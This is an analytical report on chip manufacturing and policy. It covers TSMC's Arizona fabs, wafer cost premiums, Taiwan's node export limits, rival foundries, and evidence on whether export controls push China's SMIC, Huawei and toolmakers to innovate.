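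Nvidia's commitments to suppliers are the bigger danger. They rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in its latest results, secwatch.observer reports. The commitments help Nvidia secure scarce production during a boom, but in a slump it could have to pay for chips it can't sell. Writing off a tenth of them would cost about $39 billion, roughly twice its research spending in the 2026 financial year. An open Chinese market could absorb some of those chips. Nvidia took a smaller loss of this kind, the H20 charge, when that chip lost its only customers.

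If AI orders fell, smaller suppliers would probably struggle first, along with toolmakers whose Chinese customers had already bought years' worth of equipment. The most useful test would compare companies that faced the same fall in orders but had relied on China to different degrees. If those that had relied on it more cut their research more, that would be much better evidence of harm than anything from the boom years. The comparison should use research spending in dollars, because research can rise as a share of revenue simply when revenue collapses. Cancelled products and longer gaps between generations could also be signs of harm, since a firm can keep its research budget steady while moving engineers from new designs to cheaper versions of old ones.

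Harm could also build up without a slump. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* warned that a lasting loss of market share in China could weaken the companies that depend on Chinese revenue to develop their next products. CSIS's *Designing Out U.S. Technology* argues that the long-term costs of the controls could outweigh their benefits, and that in this industry the long term is only a few years away. An early sign would be American firms failing to win customers back after Washington relaxed its rules. Nvidia may already be in that position. The United States has allowed H200 sales to China since the beginning of 2026, yet in both August and November Nvidia left data-centre processors for China out of its forecasts.

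## Do new fabs outside Taiwan advance the technology or copy it?

Political pressure has also changed where chipmakers build. The largest project is TSMC's in Arizona. The company's planned investment there has grown from $65 billion to $265 billion since early 2025, and it broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on 4 December 2026. A new fab makes chips better only if it can do something existing fabs can't. So far, TSMC's Arizona fabs have repeated what its Taiwanese fabs did years earlier. Intel, Samsung and the Japanese start-up Rapidus are more likely to add something new, but they have struggled to find customers.

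### TSMC in Arizona

Only one of TSMC's five Arizona fabs is making chips so far. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that this fab has used a 4 nm process in high volume since late 2024 and is making more than 100 million chips for Apple in 2026. The table compares Arizona's dates with Taiwan's.

| Process | Volume production in Taiwan | Earlier plans for Arizona | Actual or current date in Arizona | Lag |
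| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 nm, a refinement of 5 nm | 2020 (5 nm) | 2024, then early 2025 | Late 2024 | Over four years |
| 3 nm | End of 2022 | 2026, then 2028 | Third quarter of 2027 | Almost five years |
| 2 nm and 1.6 nm | End of 2025 (2 nm) | By 2030 | By 2030 | Up to about five years for 2 nm |
| A14 (1.4 nm) | Planned for 2028 | None | No date | Unknown |

TSMC has delayed and then brought forward the start of 3 nm production in America. TSMC (2022) planned to start in 2026, but by the time the American government awarded the company $6.6 billion under the CHIPS Act, NIST, which runs the programme, listed the start as 2028. Focus Taiwan reported that in January 2026 TSMC moved it up to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner. Zhang's transcript of TSMC's October 2026 earnings call, published by the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn, gives the third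 quarter of 2027. Customers seem to have influenced this schedule at least as much as governments did.

Building in Arizona has been slow. TSMC began work on the 4 nm fab in April 2021, according to Blackridge Research's *TSMC Arizona Fab*, and took about three and a half years to reach volume production. The 3 nm fab, already under construction in December 2022, will have taken well over four. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites a study of 635 fabs built between 1990 and 2020, which took 1.6 to 2.2 years on average, depending on the region, though many were smaller and simpler. A fairer comparison is TSMC's extra 3 nm fab in Tainan, in southern Taiwan. TSMC announced it in October 2026 and expects volume production in the first half of 2028, less than two years later.

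The Arizona fab has worked well since it began running. The City of Phoenix describes its share of working chips as comparable to that in Taiwan, and Flaherty, writing for eeNews Europe, reported that early trial runs did 4% better. TSMC can apparently transfer its experience from Taiwan to Arizona, as IBM once did between its plants, so it loses little learning by splitting production.

For AI chips, though, the tightest bottlenecks are advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, which another logic fab doesn't supply. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of AI video, cites evidence that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used about 90% of the world's supply of both in 2025, but only 12% of its advanced logic chips. C.C. Wei, who runs TSMC, said in the company's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* that packaging was so tight it was limiting customers' growth. TSMC began early work on its first Arizona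 packaging plant only in 2026. Until such a plant opens, an accelerator made in Arizona may still have to cross the Pacific for packaging.

### Taiwan's limits on its newest nodes

Taiwan's government wants TSMC's best technology to stay at home, though its policy has wavered. Under the older rule, Taiwanese chipmakers could build abroad only with technology at least two generations behind their domestic fabs (Taipei Times, 2024). In early 2025 the economy minister, J.W. Kuo, said that making 2 nm chips in America was TSMC's decision (Bamboo Works, *Taiwan lifts advanced chip manufacturing export restrictions for U.S*). By March another minister had told parliament that the government would apply an "N-1" rule to TSMC's American investment (TVBS News, 2025). N-1 means the generation before Taiwan's newest.

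Parliament then amended the Industrial Innovation Act. The new Article 22 lets officials attach conditions to investments abroad but doesn't contain the one-generation limit. heise online's *Now official* explains that the limit is government policy, which the premier confirmed when the amendment passed. A future government could therefore tighten or relax it without a new law. By the end of 2025, officials were already considering a return to a two-generation limit, according to Semicon Leaders Asia's *Taiwan Considers Tighter Export Rules for Advanced Chip Manufacturing* (2025).

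The one-generation rule has not delayed TSMC's Arizona fabs so far. The 3 nm fab will open almost two years after Taiwan moved on to 2 nm, so the rule would have allowed TSMC to open it much earlier. The rule could affect 2 nm production, though. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, reports that TSMC will start moving machines into its third fab in September 2027. If the remaining work goes as fast as TSMC plans for 3 nm, Arizona could make 2 nm chips from about the middle of 2028, the year A14 is due in Taiwan. The rule would allow that only once A14 production had begun.

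If Taiwan required fabs abroad to stay two generations behind its own, what they could make would depend on how it counted generations. Tom's Hardware reported a Taiwanese official's example in which 1.6 nm production could move abroad once Taiwan had a 1.4 nm or 1.2 nm process. By that count, 2 nm production could move too. But if only the major nodes counted (3 nm, 2 nm and A14), Arizona couldn't make 2 nm chips until Taiwan had the node after A14. American buyers would then get some chips from Taiwan instead, or get them later. The rule would not slow the development of A14, which happens in Taiwan.

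### What a wafer costs in Arizona

Estimates of the extra cost of making a wafer in the US rather than Taiwan range from under 10% to 140%. Dan Hutcheson of the research firm TechInsights told Flaherty that processing a wafer in Arizona costs TSMC less than 10% more than in Taiwan. Wages make little difference because labour is under 2% of the total, according to Tom's Hardware's *Producing wafers at TSMC Arizona is only 10% more expensive*. Silicon Wire's *TSMC Arizona Turns Profitable* cites estimates of 5% to 20% from AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, and up to 30% from the bank Macquarie. It also cites SemiAnalysis, which estimates that a 5 nm wafer costs $16,123 in the US and $6,681 in Taiwan.

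Part of the disagreement is probably about depreciation, the share of the factory's own cost assigned to each wafer. In Wccftech's example, an American fab makes a quarter as many wafers as a Taiwanese one, so depreciation per wafer is about four times as high. Building a fab in the US also costs four to five times as much as in Taiwan, according to a TSMC estimate reported in Digital Citizen's *TSMC Says US Chip Fabs Cost Up to Five Times More*. The gap per wafer should narrow as Arizona's output grows, though it may never close.

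TSMC's accounts are a better guide than any of these models because they cover what the company pays. In 2025 TSMC first expected overseas fabs to reduce that year's gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points, then lowered the estimate to between 1 and 2 (TSMC 2025). It expects a reduction of nearly 2 points in 2026, rising to 3 or 4 in later years as more fabs open. Its 2026 sales should be about $176 billion, so 2 points is about $3.5 billion. To recover all of that from customers, TSMC would have to raise wafer prices by about 2% on average. These figures cover its fabs in Japan and Germany as well as Arizona, and they already account for any higher prices it charges for wafers made abroad.

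TSMC charges more for wafers made in America. 3DTested's *TSMC's Arizona Fab 21 mass produces 4nm chips at a higher price* reports that Wei has called "USA" a premium product, and Tom's Hardware mentions a rumoured premium of 30%.

### Why costlier wafers barely affect AI chips

If fabrication were 10% of an accelerator's price, a 30% increase in wafer prices would add 3% to that price and set buyers back by about a month. The share is smaller for Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so all production costs, including memory and packaging, come to about a quarter of the price, and the wafer is only a small part of that.

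The wafer's share can be worked out roughly for the H200, which Nvidia has made on a process of the same family as Arizona's 4 nm:

- SemiAnalysis puts the cost of a 5 nm wafer in Taiwan at $6,681. TSMC's gross margin is about 66%, so it would charge its customer about $20,000.
- A wafer has room for about 60 chips as large as the H200's processor. If 40 of them work, each one costs Nvidia about $500.
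- Chinese buyers were reportedly offered the H200 at $27,000. The wafer is therefore about 2% of the price.

A 30% premium would add $150 to the cost of each chip, or 0.6% of its price. Performance per dollar grows 49% a year, so this would delay progress by about five days. If Nvidia raised its price enough to keep its 75% margin, the price would rise by $600 and the delay would be about three weeks. The largest estimate of the gap, from SemiAnalysis, is $9,442 a wafer, or $236 a chip. The share of chips that work is a guess, but if only 20 of the 60 on a wafer worked, the wafer's cost would still be less than 4% of the chips' price.

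This reasoning fails for chips that sell for little more than they cost to make. Google and Amazon don't pay Nvidia's margin on their own accelerators, so wafers are a larger share of the cost. If wafers made up a fifth of the cost of such a chip, a 30% premium would add 6% and set those companies back by almost two months. Apple doesn't pay another chip designer's margin on its phone processors either, so the same premium could raise the cost of a processor by nearly 30%, although that is only about $10 on a $1,000 phone. The reasoning fails most clearly for cheap, standard chips from older nodes, whose buyers choose mainly on price.

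### Tariffs as a reason to build

The threat of tariffs can push a chipmaker to build in the United States. When TSMC pledged an extra $100 billion in March 2025, President Trump said the investment would let it avoid high tariffs, according to the Taipei Times (2025). In January 2026 the United States and Taiwan agreed that a Taiwanese company building American fabs could import up to 2.5 times the capacity it was adding, free of any future chip tariffs, and 1.5 times once the fabs were finished. The size of the exemption depends on capacity, so a company gets the same exemption whether it copies an old process or installs a new one.

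Tariffs on imported chipmaking machines make new fabs more expensive in the United States, which imports most of its lithography machines. In a 2025 note, *The Chip Insider*, TechInsights warned that the tariffs announced that April would raise the price of one of ASML's newest machines from $500 million to $604 million. If the tariffs also covered parts and materials, American wafers would cost nearly 25% more than Taiwanese ones, instead of 10% more. The tariff rates have changed since then.

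It is hard to tell how much tariffs explain TSMC's investment in Arizona. When the company added $100 billion in July 2026, Wei cited demand from American customers and said the schedule would depend on the market. Tax relief probably matters too. The $6.6 billion grant is only 2.5% of the $265 billion investment, but the tax credit for factories is worth 35% of eligible spending. The credit covers only projects begun by the end of 2026, and TSMC broke ground on its fifth fab four weeks before that deadline.

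### Intel, Samsung and Rapidus

A second company at the leading edge could do more for progress than another TSMC fab, because it might try different technology and would give customers another supplier. Intel has the strongest claim to be doing something new. Its 18A process, in production in Arizona since 2025, moved a chip's power wiring to the back of the silicon, which frees space on the front for signals. TSMC had planned the same change for its later 1.6 nm process. Intel has designed its next process, 14A, around High-NA EUV, a newer kind of lithography that prints finer patterns. TSMC intends to wait until 2030, when Wei expects the machines to be mature and cheap enough. By buying them earlier, Intel gives ASML a customer to learn with, much as the Air Force did for the makers of early integrated circuits.

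Intel has struggled to find outside customers and has mostly used 18A for its own processors. In July 2025 it warned investors that it might pause or abandon 14A without a significant outside customer. A month later the government took a 10% stake in Intel. It had already promised Intel the money, which equaled about six months of the company's 2024 research spending, but the deal delivered it sooner and removed the requirement to meet construction milestones. The government can also buy another 5% cheaply if Intel gives up majority control of its factories. The deal therefore made Intel less likely to leave the business, but it did not provide the orders that 14A needs.

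Interest has grown since. An analyst on TSMC's July 2026 call said that several American companies were talking to Intel and Samsung. Wei replied that government money was "nice to have" but that a customer needs about five years to design for a process and reach high volume. Wei has an obvious reason to discourage customers from leaving, and a customer can move faster to a process that already works. Still, companies that began testing Intel's processes in 2025 or 2026 are unlikely to take large volumes before the late 2020s. Intel may contribute to AI chips sooner by packaging them. Another analyst on the call said Intel's EMIB-T packaging technology was gaining ground, and Wei welcomed it because easing the packaging shortage would let TSMC sell more wafers.

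Samsung's fab in Taylor, Texas, shows more directly how much a new fab needs customers. Samsung announced it in 2021 and planned to open it in 2024, but delayed the project because it lacked orders. The US government cut its proposed grant from $6.4 billion to $4.7 billion in December 2024. Tesla revived the fab in July 2025 by agreeing to buy $16.5 billion of chips by the end of 2033. The deal gives the fab one large outside customer, but it is worth about $2 billion a year, roughly 1% of TSMC's sales in 2026, which is too little to bring Samsung close to TSMC's scale. Samsung also developed the 2 nm process for Taylor in South Korea, so the Texas fab is a copy in the same sense as TSMC's.

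Rapidus would not exist at this scale without the Japanese government. Eight companies, including Toyota and Sony, founded it in 2022 with ¥7.3 billion, and the government had approved about ¥1.7 trillion for it by the spring of 2025. IBM supplied the basic 2 nm technology. Rapidus showed its first working 2 nm transistors in July 2025 and aims for volume production in 2027, about two years behind TSMC. Its transistors are unlikely to advance the frontier, but its plan to process wafers one at a time instead of in batches might, because it could get finished chips to customers sooner and let engineers learn from each wafer.

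New entrants may also end up relying on TSMC. In October 2026, Wei said TSMC was discussing the use of capacity at Terafab, Elon Musk's factory project, but insisted that TSMC would have to run any plant involved.

### The CHIPS Act's research money

Officials planned to spend much of the CHIPS Act's research money on shared facilities of the kind Sematech once ran. Natcast, the non-profit set up to run the main research centre, planned a design centre in California, a pilot line in Arizona for trying out new processes and packaging, and a site in Albany, New York, where companies could use EUV machines. The Albany site opened in July 2025. A month later the Commerce Department took back up to two-thirds of the research money, arguing that the department's previous leadership had set up Natcast unlawfully, and Natcast laid off most of its staff.

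The department then began using research money to buy stakes in individual companies. In December 2025 it offered up to $150 million to xLight, an American start-up developing a more powerful light source for EUV machines. If the light source works, it could improve lithography everywhere. But private investors can also fund this kind of work, while few companies will pay for a pilot line that their rivals can use.

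The cut would probably slow progress only slightly. Ten years of full funding would have put buyers about three months ahead, so cutting it by two-thirds would delay them by about two months, or less if the department spends the money on other useful research.

### Scarce engineers

A shortage of skilled engineers may limit chipmaking more than money does. Labour is less than 2% of the cost of a wafer, so a chipmaker could afford to pay its engineers more, but higher pay doesn't quickly produce people who know how to run a leading-edge fab. In July 2023 TSMC postponed its American 4 nm fab because too few local workers could install the machines, and it sent technicians from Taiwan to help. Working habits also differ. Wccftech repeats the claim that a machine that breaks down at 1 a.m. is fixed by 2 a.m. in Taiwan but not until the next morning in America.

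In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* (2025), Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt thought a significant expansion of production over ten years was plausible. But they concluded that, because of shortages of skilled people, expanding factories alone was unlikely to give the world more than 10³⁶ operations of cumulative computing by 2034.

That ceiling is far above the current trend. Epoch AI's figures imply a world stock of about 22 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. If the stock kept growing by a factor of 2.6 each year and every chip ran at full speed, the chips would have performed about 4 × 10³³ operations in total by the end of 2034, or 1/250 of the ceiling. The finding therefore rules out some extreme forecasts of rapid growth, but it doesn't mean that a shortage of engineers will slow the current trend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise judges that limits on chip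 production are unlikely to stop the largest training runs from growing before 2030, if investment continues.

Politics could make the shortage worse if duplicate sites took engineers away from developing the next node. TSMC shows little sign of this so far. A14 is due two to three years after 2 nm, much the same gap as between TSMC's earlier nodes. TSMC promises 10–15% more speed from A14 than from 2 nm at the same power, or 25–30% less power at the same speed. It promised almost the same gains for 2 nm over 3 nm. But schedules are a crude test, because A14 takes five to seven years from development to high volume. The loss of engineers who moved to Arizona in 2025 or 2026 might affect only the node after it.

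There is also reason to expect the effect to be small. TSMC plans 13 new fabs in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six abroad, so at least two-thirds of its need for start-up teams comes from building at home. The foreign fabs would have needed engineers even if TSMC had built them in Taiwan, where they would have competed with its other fabs for local graduates. Over time, a fab in Phoenix can train people whom TSMC could not have hired in Taiwan.

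Duplication is more serious between rival companies. TSMC, Samsung, Intel and Rapidus have each needed a team to get a 2 nm-class process working, and each team must rediscover much of what the others have learned. In return, the companies try some different approaches, such as Intel's early use of High-NA machines. A different approach is worth more than another copy of the same process, but only if the company trying it finds enough customers to keep going.

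### Insurance and its price

The best argument for copying TSMC's fabs overseas is that the copies might keep working if the fabs in Taiwan could not. Suppose the overseas fabs eventually cost TSMC 4 points of margin, or about $7 billion a year at 2026 sales. If they could keep 30% of its output going for a year in which the rest stopped, they would save about $53 billion of sales. They would be worth their cost if the chance of such a stoppage were above 13% a year.

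That counts only TSMC's own sales, and its customers would lose far more. A $500 processor from TSMC goes into a $27,000 accelerator, and a data centre is useless without accelerators. If each dollar of TSMC's output supported ten dollars of sales by other companies, the fabs would be worth their cost at an annual risk of about 1.3%. Many of those who benefit from this insurance don't pay for it, so TSMC and its customers would not choose enough of it by themselves. This is a sound reason for a subsidy even if the fabs never improve the chips.

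In 2026 the new fabs still provide much less insurance than this. One working fab cannot replace 30% of TSMC's output, and its chips need packaging that is mostly done in Taiwan. The City of Phoenix reports that about 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and below will eventually be in Arizona, but most of that capacity is years away.

Even a complete set of American fabs would do more to protect the supply of chips than progress in chip technology. If Taiwan were cut off, the fabs could keep making their existing chips, but the engineers who develop new nodes would still be in Taiwan. In March 2025 TSMC also promised to build a research centre in Arizona, which could preserve some ability to develop new nodes. The centre will be able to do less the more closely Taiwan guards its newest technology.

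## Do countries that are cut off innovate more?

TSMC's Arizona fabs copy technology the company already has. China is attempting a much larger copying project, because its firms can't buy the best chips or the machines that make them. Some critics of export controls expect them to backfire by making Chinese engineers more inventive. If the critics are right, the controls could even speed up progress worldwide, since more people would be working on the same hard problems.

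Firms that lose an important input tend to shift their research towards replacing it. In chips, though, most of what Chinese firms have built this way already existed elsewhere. The rare-earth shortage that China caused in 2010 led to new technology, because many of the firms it hit were already at the frontier and had nobody to copy.

### How scarcity redirects research

When an input becomes more expensive, firms have more reason to develop ways to use less of it, which economists call induced innovation. Suppose a carmaker puts $5 of a rare metal into each electric motor, and could spend $10 million on a design that needs half as much. At a million motors a year, the design saves $2.5 million a year and takes four years to pay for itself. If the metal's price rises tenfold, the design saves $25 million a year and pays for itself in under five months. An export ban works like an extremely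 high price.

The incentive is strongest when a firm can't easily switch to another input. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs a firm uses when their relative price changes by 1%. If the elasticity is below one and the price of an input rises, the firm cuts its use of that input by proportionally less than the price increase. It then spends a larger share of its budget on the input, so inventions that save it become more valuable.

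The theory predicts the direction of research, but not the total amount. Unless a firm hires more engineers, those who redesign a motor have to stop working on something else. Their work advances the frontier only if it produces something new that is useful even to people who can still buy the original. A Chinese copy of an ASML machine would be very valuable to China but would do little for TSMC. Losing access to imports and foreign partners can also make firms less inventive, because both bring in knowledge.

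### How SMIC makes advanced chips without EUV

SMIC prints its finest patterns with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. The best of these, called immersion machines, hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer. The closest spacing of lines, or pitch, that a machine can print in one exposure is roughly

pitch = 2 × *k* × *λ* ÷ *NA*

Here *λ* is the wavelength of the light, *NA* measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and *k* depends on the process and in practice can't go much below 0.28. Immersion machines use light of 193 nm and have an *NA* of 1.35, so the closest lines they can print in one exposure are about 80 nm apart. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, and an EUV machine can print lines about 30 nm apart in one exposure.

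SMIC gets below 80 nm by multi-patterning, which means building up one layer in several rounds. In the simplest version, the machine prints every second line, then the lines in between. In another, engineers print a line, grow a thin film on both sides of it and remove the original, which leaves two lines in place of one. Repeating the process gives four lines.

Every extra round takes time and adds a chance of error. Suppose a chip has ten layers that each need three extra rounds, and each round spoils 1% of the chips. About 74% would be left unspoiled (0.99^30), so each working chip would cost 35% more, before counting the extra machine time. SMIC doesn't publish its yields, so outsiders can only guess at the real added cost.

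The best evidence of what SMIC can do comes from teardowns, in which engineers take apart chips already on sale. Huawei's Kirin 9030, a phone processor released in late 2025, uses SMIC's N+3 process, the third generation of its 7 nm technology. *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* (James, 2026) reports that SemiAnalysis measured metal lines as little as 32.5 nm apart. That is tighter than on Intel's 18A, which can space its lines more widely because its power wiring is on the back. N+3 still fits 38% fewer transistors than 18A into the same area, so the same circuit would need about 60% more silicon.

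Shilov (2026), in *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A*, compares the density of SMIC's N+3 process to TSMC's N6, which TSMC has made in volume since 2020. That puts SMIC about five years behind on density. N+3 is also slower and less energy-efficient than modern processes. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, also describes steady gains in density but a significant gap in efficiency.

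Multi-patterning was invented outside China. TSMC used it for its first 7 nm process in 2018, and Intel relied on it for a 10 nm process that arrived years late. SMIC seems to have pushed it further than either, but companies that can buy EUV machines have little reason to do the same.

The controls have brought SMIC plenty of customers. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that the company's quarterly revenue passed $3 billion for the first time in the second quarter of 2026, up 36.1% on a year earlier. Its factories ran at 93.7% of capacity. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026) puts third-quarter revenue at $3.19 billion, with 90.8% of it from China. SMIC's third-quarter revenue was about 7% of what TSMC sells in an average quarter.

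### Huawei's AI chips

Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, has about three-quarters of the computing power of Nvidia's H100. According to the state-run Global Times, Huawei says its next big improvement, the Ascend 960DT, should be ready in the first quarter of 2027, nine months ahead of the original target, with further upgrades every year until 2029 (Ma (2026), in *China's chip push gains momentum*).

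Even by its own claims, Huawei is well behind Nvidia. In September 2025 Huawei said its Ascend 960 would perform two quadrillion 8-bit operations a second. That gives it a total processing performance of 16,000, almost the same as Nvidia's H200, which went on sale in 2024. Nvidia's B300, from 2025, scores 3.5 times as much. Huawei's 910C scores about 12,200, so the company's best chip would improve by about 15% a year between early 2025 and early 2027. Nvidia's best chips have been improving by about 52% a year.

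Huawei partly makes up for weaker chips by using more of them. Its CloudMatrix system, introduced in 2025, links 384 Ascend chips with optical cables so that they can work on one job. A buyer with enough electricity can get a powerful computer this way, but it takes many more chips than an Nvidia system would, and China is short of chips. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) reports that fifteen Chinese AI chip companies are competing for SMIC's 7 nm production, and describes this limited capacity as a more immediate constraint than the ability to design chips.

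Memory is another constraint. Huawei said in 2025 that its next Ascend chips would use its own high-bandwidth memory (HBM). CXMT, China's main DRAM maker, announced in September 2026 that it was mass-producing its fifth generation of DRAM. The products it unveiled were LPDDR5X chips, which are used in phones and laptops. Making HBM also requires stacking memory chips, connecting them vertically and getting nearly every layer to work. The announcement is therefore evidence that CXMT can make better memory chips, but not that it can supply HBM in volume.

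### Replacing foreign machines

Multi-patterning needs extra rounds of deposition (adding thin films) and etching (removing material), and Chinese toolmakers are much stronger in these steps than in lithography. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that they now outsell KLA in etch and deposition. KLA mainly makes inspection equipment, so Applied Materials or Lam Research would be a tougher comparison. Still, Chinese toolmakers have clearly grown since 2023, when they supplied only about a tenth of the equipment bought in China.

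Lithography is much harder to replace. Li (2026) reports in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* that China has begun producing its own immersion DUV machines, but only for limited commercial use. James puts China's output at five machines a year, compared with 130 for ASML. Citing the Financial Times, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* that Huawei is funding lithography suppliers and pushing their tools into SMIC's factories. The leading Chinese machine uses lenses that the German firm Zeiss sells only to ASML, so it is not yet fully domestic.

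China's EUV work is at an earlier stage. WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) reports that Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, confirmed in October 2026 that China is developing its own EUV lithography. A prototype exists, but James reports that it has made no chips. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, is also sceptical about how close China is to ASML.

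A Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, has shown a 15-watt EUV light source. The company claims that 90% of it is Chinese-made, but mass production is three to five years away (Li (2026), *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). ASML needed about 250 watts to print 125 wafers an hour. At 15 watts, each exposure would take far longer, so the same machine would print perhaps ten wafers an hour.

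Low, Turner and Dean (2026), in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, used ASML's history to estimate how long China might still need to develop its own lithography machines. Their starting estimate is the late 2030s for commercial-scale EUV machines and the mid-2030s for immersion DUV. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and China has to replace ASML's whole network of suppliers. China could be faster because it has heavy state support and can study a design that already works, whereas ASML had to find out whether EUV lithography was possible at all.

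### Evidence from Chinese firms under earlier controls

The best statistical evidence that controls stimulate research comes from a 2007 American rule on products with both civilian and military uses. Officials first proposed to control 77 types of product, then dropped 18. Liu and colleagues therefore used a sample of 10,382 Chinese firms to compare those that had imported the controlled products with those that had imported only the dropped ones.

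Affected firms' imports of the controlled products from the United States fell by 89.5%, and imports from other countries replaced only part of the loss. The firms' research spending rose by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%. Patents related to the controlled products rose most, by 65.1%, but patents on other subjects also rose, by 41.6%, so the firms did more than look for direct replacements. Their sales fell by 3.4%.

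Domestic suppliers of the controlled products increased their patenting in those technologies by 361%, but from a low base. The rate rose from about one patent a year for every 50 suppliers to one for every 11. Liu and colleagues had to identify the suppliers from 2014 tax records, which leave out any that had closed by then.

The patent results held up when Liu and colleagues compared only closely matched firms, but the rise in research spending was no longer statistically significant. According to the think tank CEPA, another study found that controls between 2007 and 2019 led Chinese technology manufacturers to produce "more high-quality innovations".

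Studies of the Entity List are less encouraging for China. *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), identified 182 listed firms in a patent database and compared those added since 2013 with similar firms that were not on the list. Listed firms' patent applications fell by 9.9%, or by 14.0% after weighting each patent by how often later patents cited it. *Trading Quality for Quantity?* (2025) covers 2,891 manufacturers on Chinese stock markets. Those subject to the Entity List applied for more patents, but the quality fell, judging by the rate of fast-track grants.

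| Study | Restriction | Patent applications | Evidence on quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues | Certain products, from 2007 | Up 41.3% | Granted patents also rose |
| Cao and colleagues | Certain firms, 2013–2019 | Down 9.9% | Citation-weighted patents fell 14.0% |
| *Trading Quality for Quantity?* | Certain firms, 2018–2023 | Up | Rate of fast-track grants fell |

The results may differ because the firms lost different things. The 2007 rule took away products, but most firms could still work with American researchers. Cao and colleagues found that firms on the Entity List collaborated less with American inventors, and that the fall in patents came entirely from firms that had worked with Americans before. Listed firms without such ties patented more. Firms seem to invent more when they lose access to a product, but losing collaborators makes inventing harder. The October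 2022 controls took away both products and collaborators, because they also restricted Americans from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips.

None of these studies measures whether anyone made a better chip. Most of the firms studied are outside the chip industry, and patent counts are an especially poor measure of innovation in China, where local governments have paid firms to file patents. The Entity List also mostly targets important firms with advanced technology, so the findings may not apply to other firms.

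### What China's rare-earth restrictions did in 2010

China has also cut off other countries. In 2009 it mined 98% of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in magnets, catalysts and lighting. In July 2010 it cut its export quota for the rest of the year by 72%. It reportedly halted shipments to Japan after the two countries clashed over disputed islands that September. Prices rose between 10-fold and 45-fold. China lifted the quotas in 2015, after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

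Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, measured how industries responded. They scored each industry by how much of each rare earth it needed and how hard that metal was to replace. Motors with dysprosium magnets scored high because substitutes were inadequate, while nickel-based batteries scored lower because lithium batteries could replace them. Alfaro and colleagues then used a language model to identify patents for using rare earths more efficiently or replacing them.

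Outside China, an industry one standard deviation more exposed to the shortage had 7.4% more of these patents after 2010. The South Korean firm Daesung Electric, for example, redesigned a position sensor to work without a rare-earth magnet, and mentioned the recent price rise in its patent application. There was no clear increase inside China, where rare earths were still plentiful.

Exports from the exposed industries also grew faster, by 0.35 percentage points a year for each standard deviation of exposure, which made them about 3% higher after eight years. In an economic model that Alfaro and colleagues fitted to the data, new technology offset almost all the harm to other countries.

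This is better evidence that scarcity can advance the frontier than anything from China's chip industry. The firms that responded, including Toyota, Hitachi and Philips, couldn't copy a rival's solution because none existed. But the model fits the data only if research on one input partly displaces other innovation. Alfaro and colleagues suggest that something needed for innovation may be in fixed supply. Skilled researchers are an obvious candidate. The world may therefore have gained better motors at the expense of some other inventions.

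New supply came slowly. The Australian firm Lynas opened a processing plant in Malaysia in 2013, while the main American mine went bankrupt and resumed production only in 2018. Mining and processing remained heavily dependent on China.

### Gallium, germanium and the newer controls

China's later controls cover materials closer to the chip industry. In 2023, China began requiring export licences for gallium, which manufacturers use in radio chips and efficient power supplies, and germanium, which they use in optical fibre and infrared lenses. It banned sales of both to the United States in December 2024, then suspended the ban in November 2025. The processors in AI accelerators need little of either, though data centres use both in other equipment.

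By late 2025 gallium and germanium cost more than twice as much outside China as they had in mid-2023. Higher prices do little to increase supply quickly, because gallium is a by-product of refining aluminium ore and germanium comes mostly from zinc. Nobody would smelt much more zinc just to get a little extra germanium. Refineries outside China can install equipment to recover the metals, but this takes years.

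China's April 2025 controls on rare earths and magnets had a faster effect, mainly on carmakers. Ford closed a Chicago factory for about a week because it ran short of magnets. That October, China announced much wider rules, which it soon suspended, that would have covered rare-earth products made anywhere in the world. They would also have covered processing equipment, technical information and help from Chinese nationals, according to IFP (2025). Restricting know-how makes it harder for other countries to build their own refineries, so China may have learned from 2010 that it has to slow its customers' search for alternatives.

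If the response follows the pattern of 2010, much of it won't appear in patent data yet. Daesung filed its application about a year after prices peaked, and patent offices take time to publish and grant applications. Even a strong response might do little for computing, since a motor that needs less dysprosium doesn't make an AI chip faster.

### Has Chinese work reached the frontier?

The clearest example of a method that spread abroad is software from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In December 2024 DeepSeek released a language model that it had trained on about 2,000 H800s, Nvidia chips with slower links between them. The company's engineers had written code that kept the chips calculating while data moved between them, so the slow links mattered less. They later published some of their communication code, and developers elsewhere built it into widely used programs for running large models.

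DeepSeek's code spread because moving data between chips is a problem even for people with the best hardware. SMIC's version of multi-patterning, by contrast, solves a problem that other leading chipmakers don't have. DeepSeek might have written the same code without export controls, since any company wants to get more from its chips. The code also improves how hardware is used rather than the hardware itself.

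Chinese chip designers may eventually produce something similar in hardware. At a Beijing conference in September 2026, they concentrated on stacking chips and on doing calculations inside memory, which reduces the need to move data. Memory speed limits AI chips everywhere, so an advance would be useful worldwide. But foreign firms have a head start in both. In 2021, Samsung showed HBM that could do calculations, and AMD has sold processors with stacked memory since 2022.

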